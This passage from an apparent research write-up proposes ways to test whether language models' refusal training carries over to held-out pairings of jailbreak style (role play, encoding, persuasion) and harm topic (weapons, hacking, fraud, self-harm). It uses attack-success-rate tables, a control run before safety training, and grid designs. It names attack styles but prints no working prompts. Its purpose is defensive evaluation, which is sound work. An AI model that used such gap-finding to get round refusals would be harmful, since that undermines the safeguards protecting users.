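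A likely source is the pretrained network that both methods used, which had learned from text in 104 languages. If it represents nouns in Wolof and Vietnamese in similar ways, a classifier trained on Vietnamese can work on Wolof without labeled Wolof examples. Accuracy at tagging parts of speech was 12.6% for Guaraní, compared with 86.7% for Galician. Ponti and colleagues attribute this variation partly to some languages, including Guaraní, being missing from pretraining, and partly to small amounts of training data.

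Thus, when a path is missing, the training data alone don't determine the answer, but a model may still get it right. Similarly, a model that has read about weapons in novels, manuals and news reports may recognize the topic in role play and refuse, even if its safety training never connects weapons to role play.

The similarity between training and test languages also affected the results, as the next table shows. Ponti and colleagues used language families to choose smaller sets of languages in which the training and test languages were either as similar or as different as possible.

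| | 11 languages, similar | 11 languages, different | 22 languages, similar | 22 languages, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parts of speech (accuracy)** | 72.44 | 53.25 | 66.59 | 63.22 |
| **Names (F1)** | 89.51 | 81.73 | 86.78 | 85.12 |

With 11 languages, similarity made a difference of 19 points for parts of speech. With 22, the difference was about 3 points, because scores rose for the dissimilar languages and fell for the similar ones. So a training grid can make the test easier by including cells similar to the test cells, as well as by including many cells. A researcher who reports that refusals carried over to requests about hacking should also say whether training included a similar topic, such as online fraud.

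### The nearest evidence from safety training

An initial search found no study that trained a model to refuse while leaving out specific pairings of attack style and harm topic. The search wasn't exhaustive, and such a study may exist under another name. Without one, the drop in refusals on pairings left out of training is unknown, as is the number of pairings that training needs to include.

The closest evidence from safety research comes from Kang and colleagues, who got somewhat more refusals by training on jailbreak prompts spread across a model's internal space than by training on the same number chosen at random. This fits the finding from image research that variety helps when the amount of data is fixed. But they didn't hold out pairings of style and topic, so the gain could come from better coverage of familiar attacks rather than generalization to new pairings.

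Their work on mathematics gives another reason for caution about human labels. They looked for the main directions in which a model's internal activations vary across a collection of worked solutions, and treated these directions as the model's own skills. Two models given the same collection had different skills. The strongest direction in Llama3-8B separated symbolic calculus from conceptual reasoning about things like graphs, while in Qwen2.5-3B it separated calculus from proofs about strategies in games. Choosing training data along a useful direction for each model also worked better than choosing it by human-defined skills.

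If models also divide up harmful requests differently, a grid that leaves only small gaps for one model may leave large gaps for another. Training cells that worked for an earlier model may not work as well for its successor, so developers should repeat the test when the underlying model changes.

### What the model learned before

In all these designs, a combination is held out only from the safety training under study. The model may already have been trained on harmful role-play requests about weapons, for example, through earlier safety training, pretraining text that includes published jailbreaks and the refusals to them, or instruction data written by another chatbot.

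Researchers can rarely search all this material, but they can test the model before safety training as a control. This test uses the same harmful requests and benign counterparts as the final test, from every combination of attack style and harm topic, with the same judge and number of attempts. It shows how much of the final result was there from the start.

The combination penalty can't show this because it compares only two finished models. With the attack success rate before training added, a researcher can calculate how much of the improvement carried over to the held-out cell:

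share carried over = (ASR_before − ASR_without) / (ASR_before − ASR_with).

ASR_without and ASR_with are the same two rates as in the combination penalty. The table combines the earlier illustration with two invented starting points.

| | Before training | Trained without the cell | Trained with the cell | Penalty | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60% | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 86% |
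| **Model B** | 14% | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 20% |

Both models have the same penalty and the same final rates. But Model A learned most of its refusals of these requests from training on other cells, while Model B already refused most of these requests and gained little from that training. Reporting only the 12% attack success on an unseen combination would make the two look equally good at generalizing. The share becomes unreliable when the rates before training and after full training are close, because a small error then changes it a lot.

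The starting model has to be able to answer requests. A model fresh from pretraining may continue a question with more questions, which a judge would count as harmless even though the model hasn't refused. A model fine-tuned only to be helpful, like the one Del Pinal and colleagues used, is a better starting point.

A high attack success rate before safety training doesn't prove that the combination is new to the model. Earlier training may have taught the model to recognize harmful role play without making it refuse, or later fine-tuning may have suppressed refusals that a few examples can bring back. The control therefore doesn't measure how ready the model was to learn to refuse.

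### Two grids with the same number of cells

A researcher can test the effect of the grid itself by training the same starting model on two sets of cells that differ only in their paths. The table shows one such pair. B marks the cells in the two-block design, and R marks the cells in the ring design, which form one connected loop.

| | Fraud | Weapons | Self-harm | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
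| **Plain request** | B, R | B, R | | |
| **Role play** | B | B, R | R | |
| **Encoding** | | | B, R | B, R |
| **Persuasion** | R | | B | B, R |

Each design uses eight cells, two from every row and two from every column, so each style and topic gets the same amount of training in both. Six cells are empty in both designs and can serve as the test. A path of three lines connects the style and topic of each test cell in the ring, but no such pair is connected by any path in the blocks.

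If the model trained on the ring refuses more of the harmful requests in those six cells but no more of their benign counterparts, the connections between training cells probably helped. The researcher should repeat the comparison with the styles and topics in a different order, because the ring's cells may happen to resemble the test cells more closely.

If both models do equally well, the paths weren't necessary. The model may have learned to recognize harm in general during pretraining, or it may be following a simple cue, which would show up as frequent refusals of the benign counterparts. If both do badly but a model trained on twelve cells does well, the model can generalize only across small gaps in the training combinations. The developer would then need to train on many more pairings than the theoretical minimum, or find a training method that generalizes better from the same pairings.
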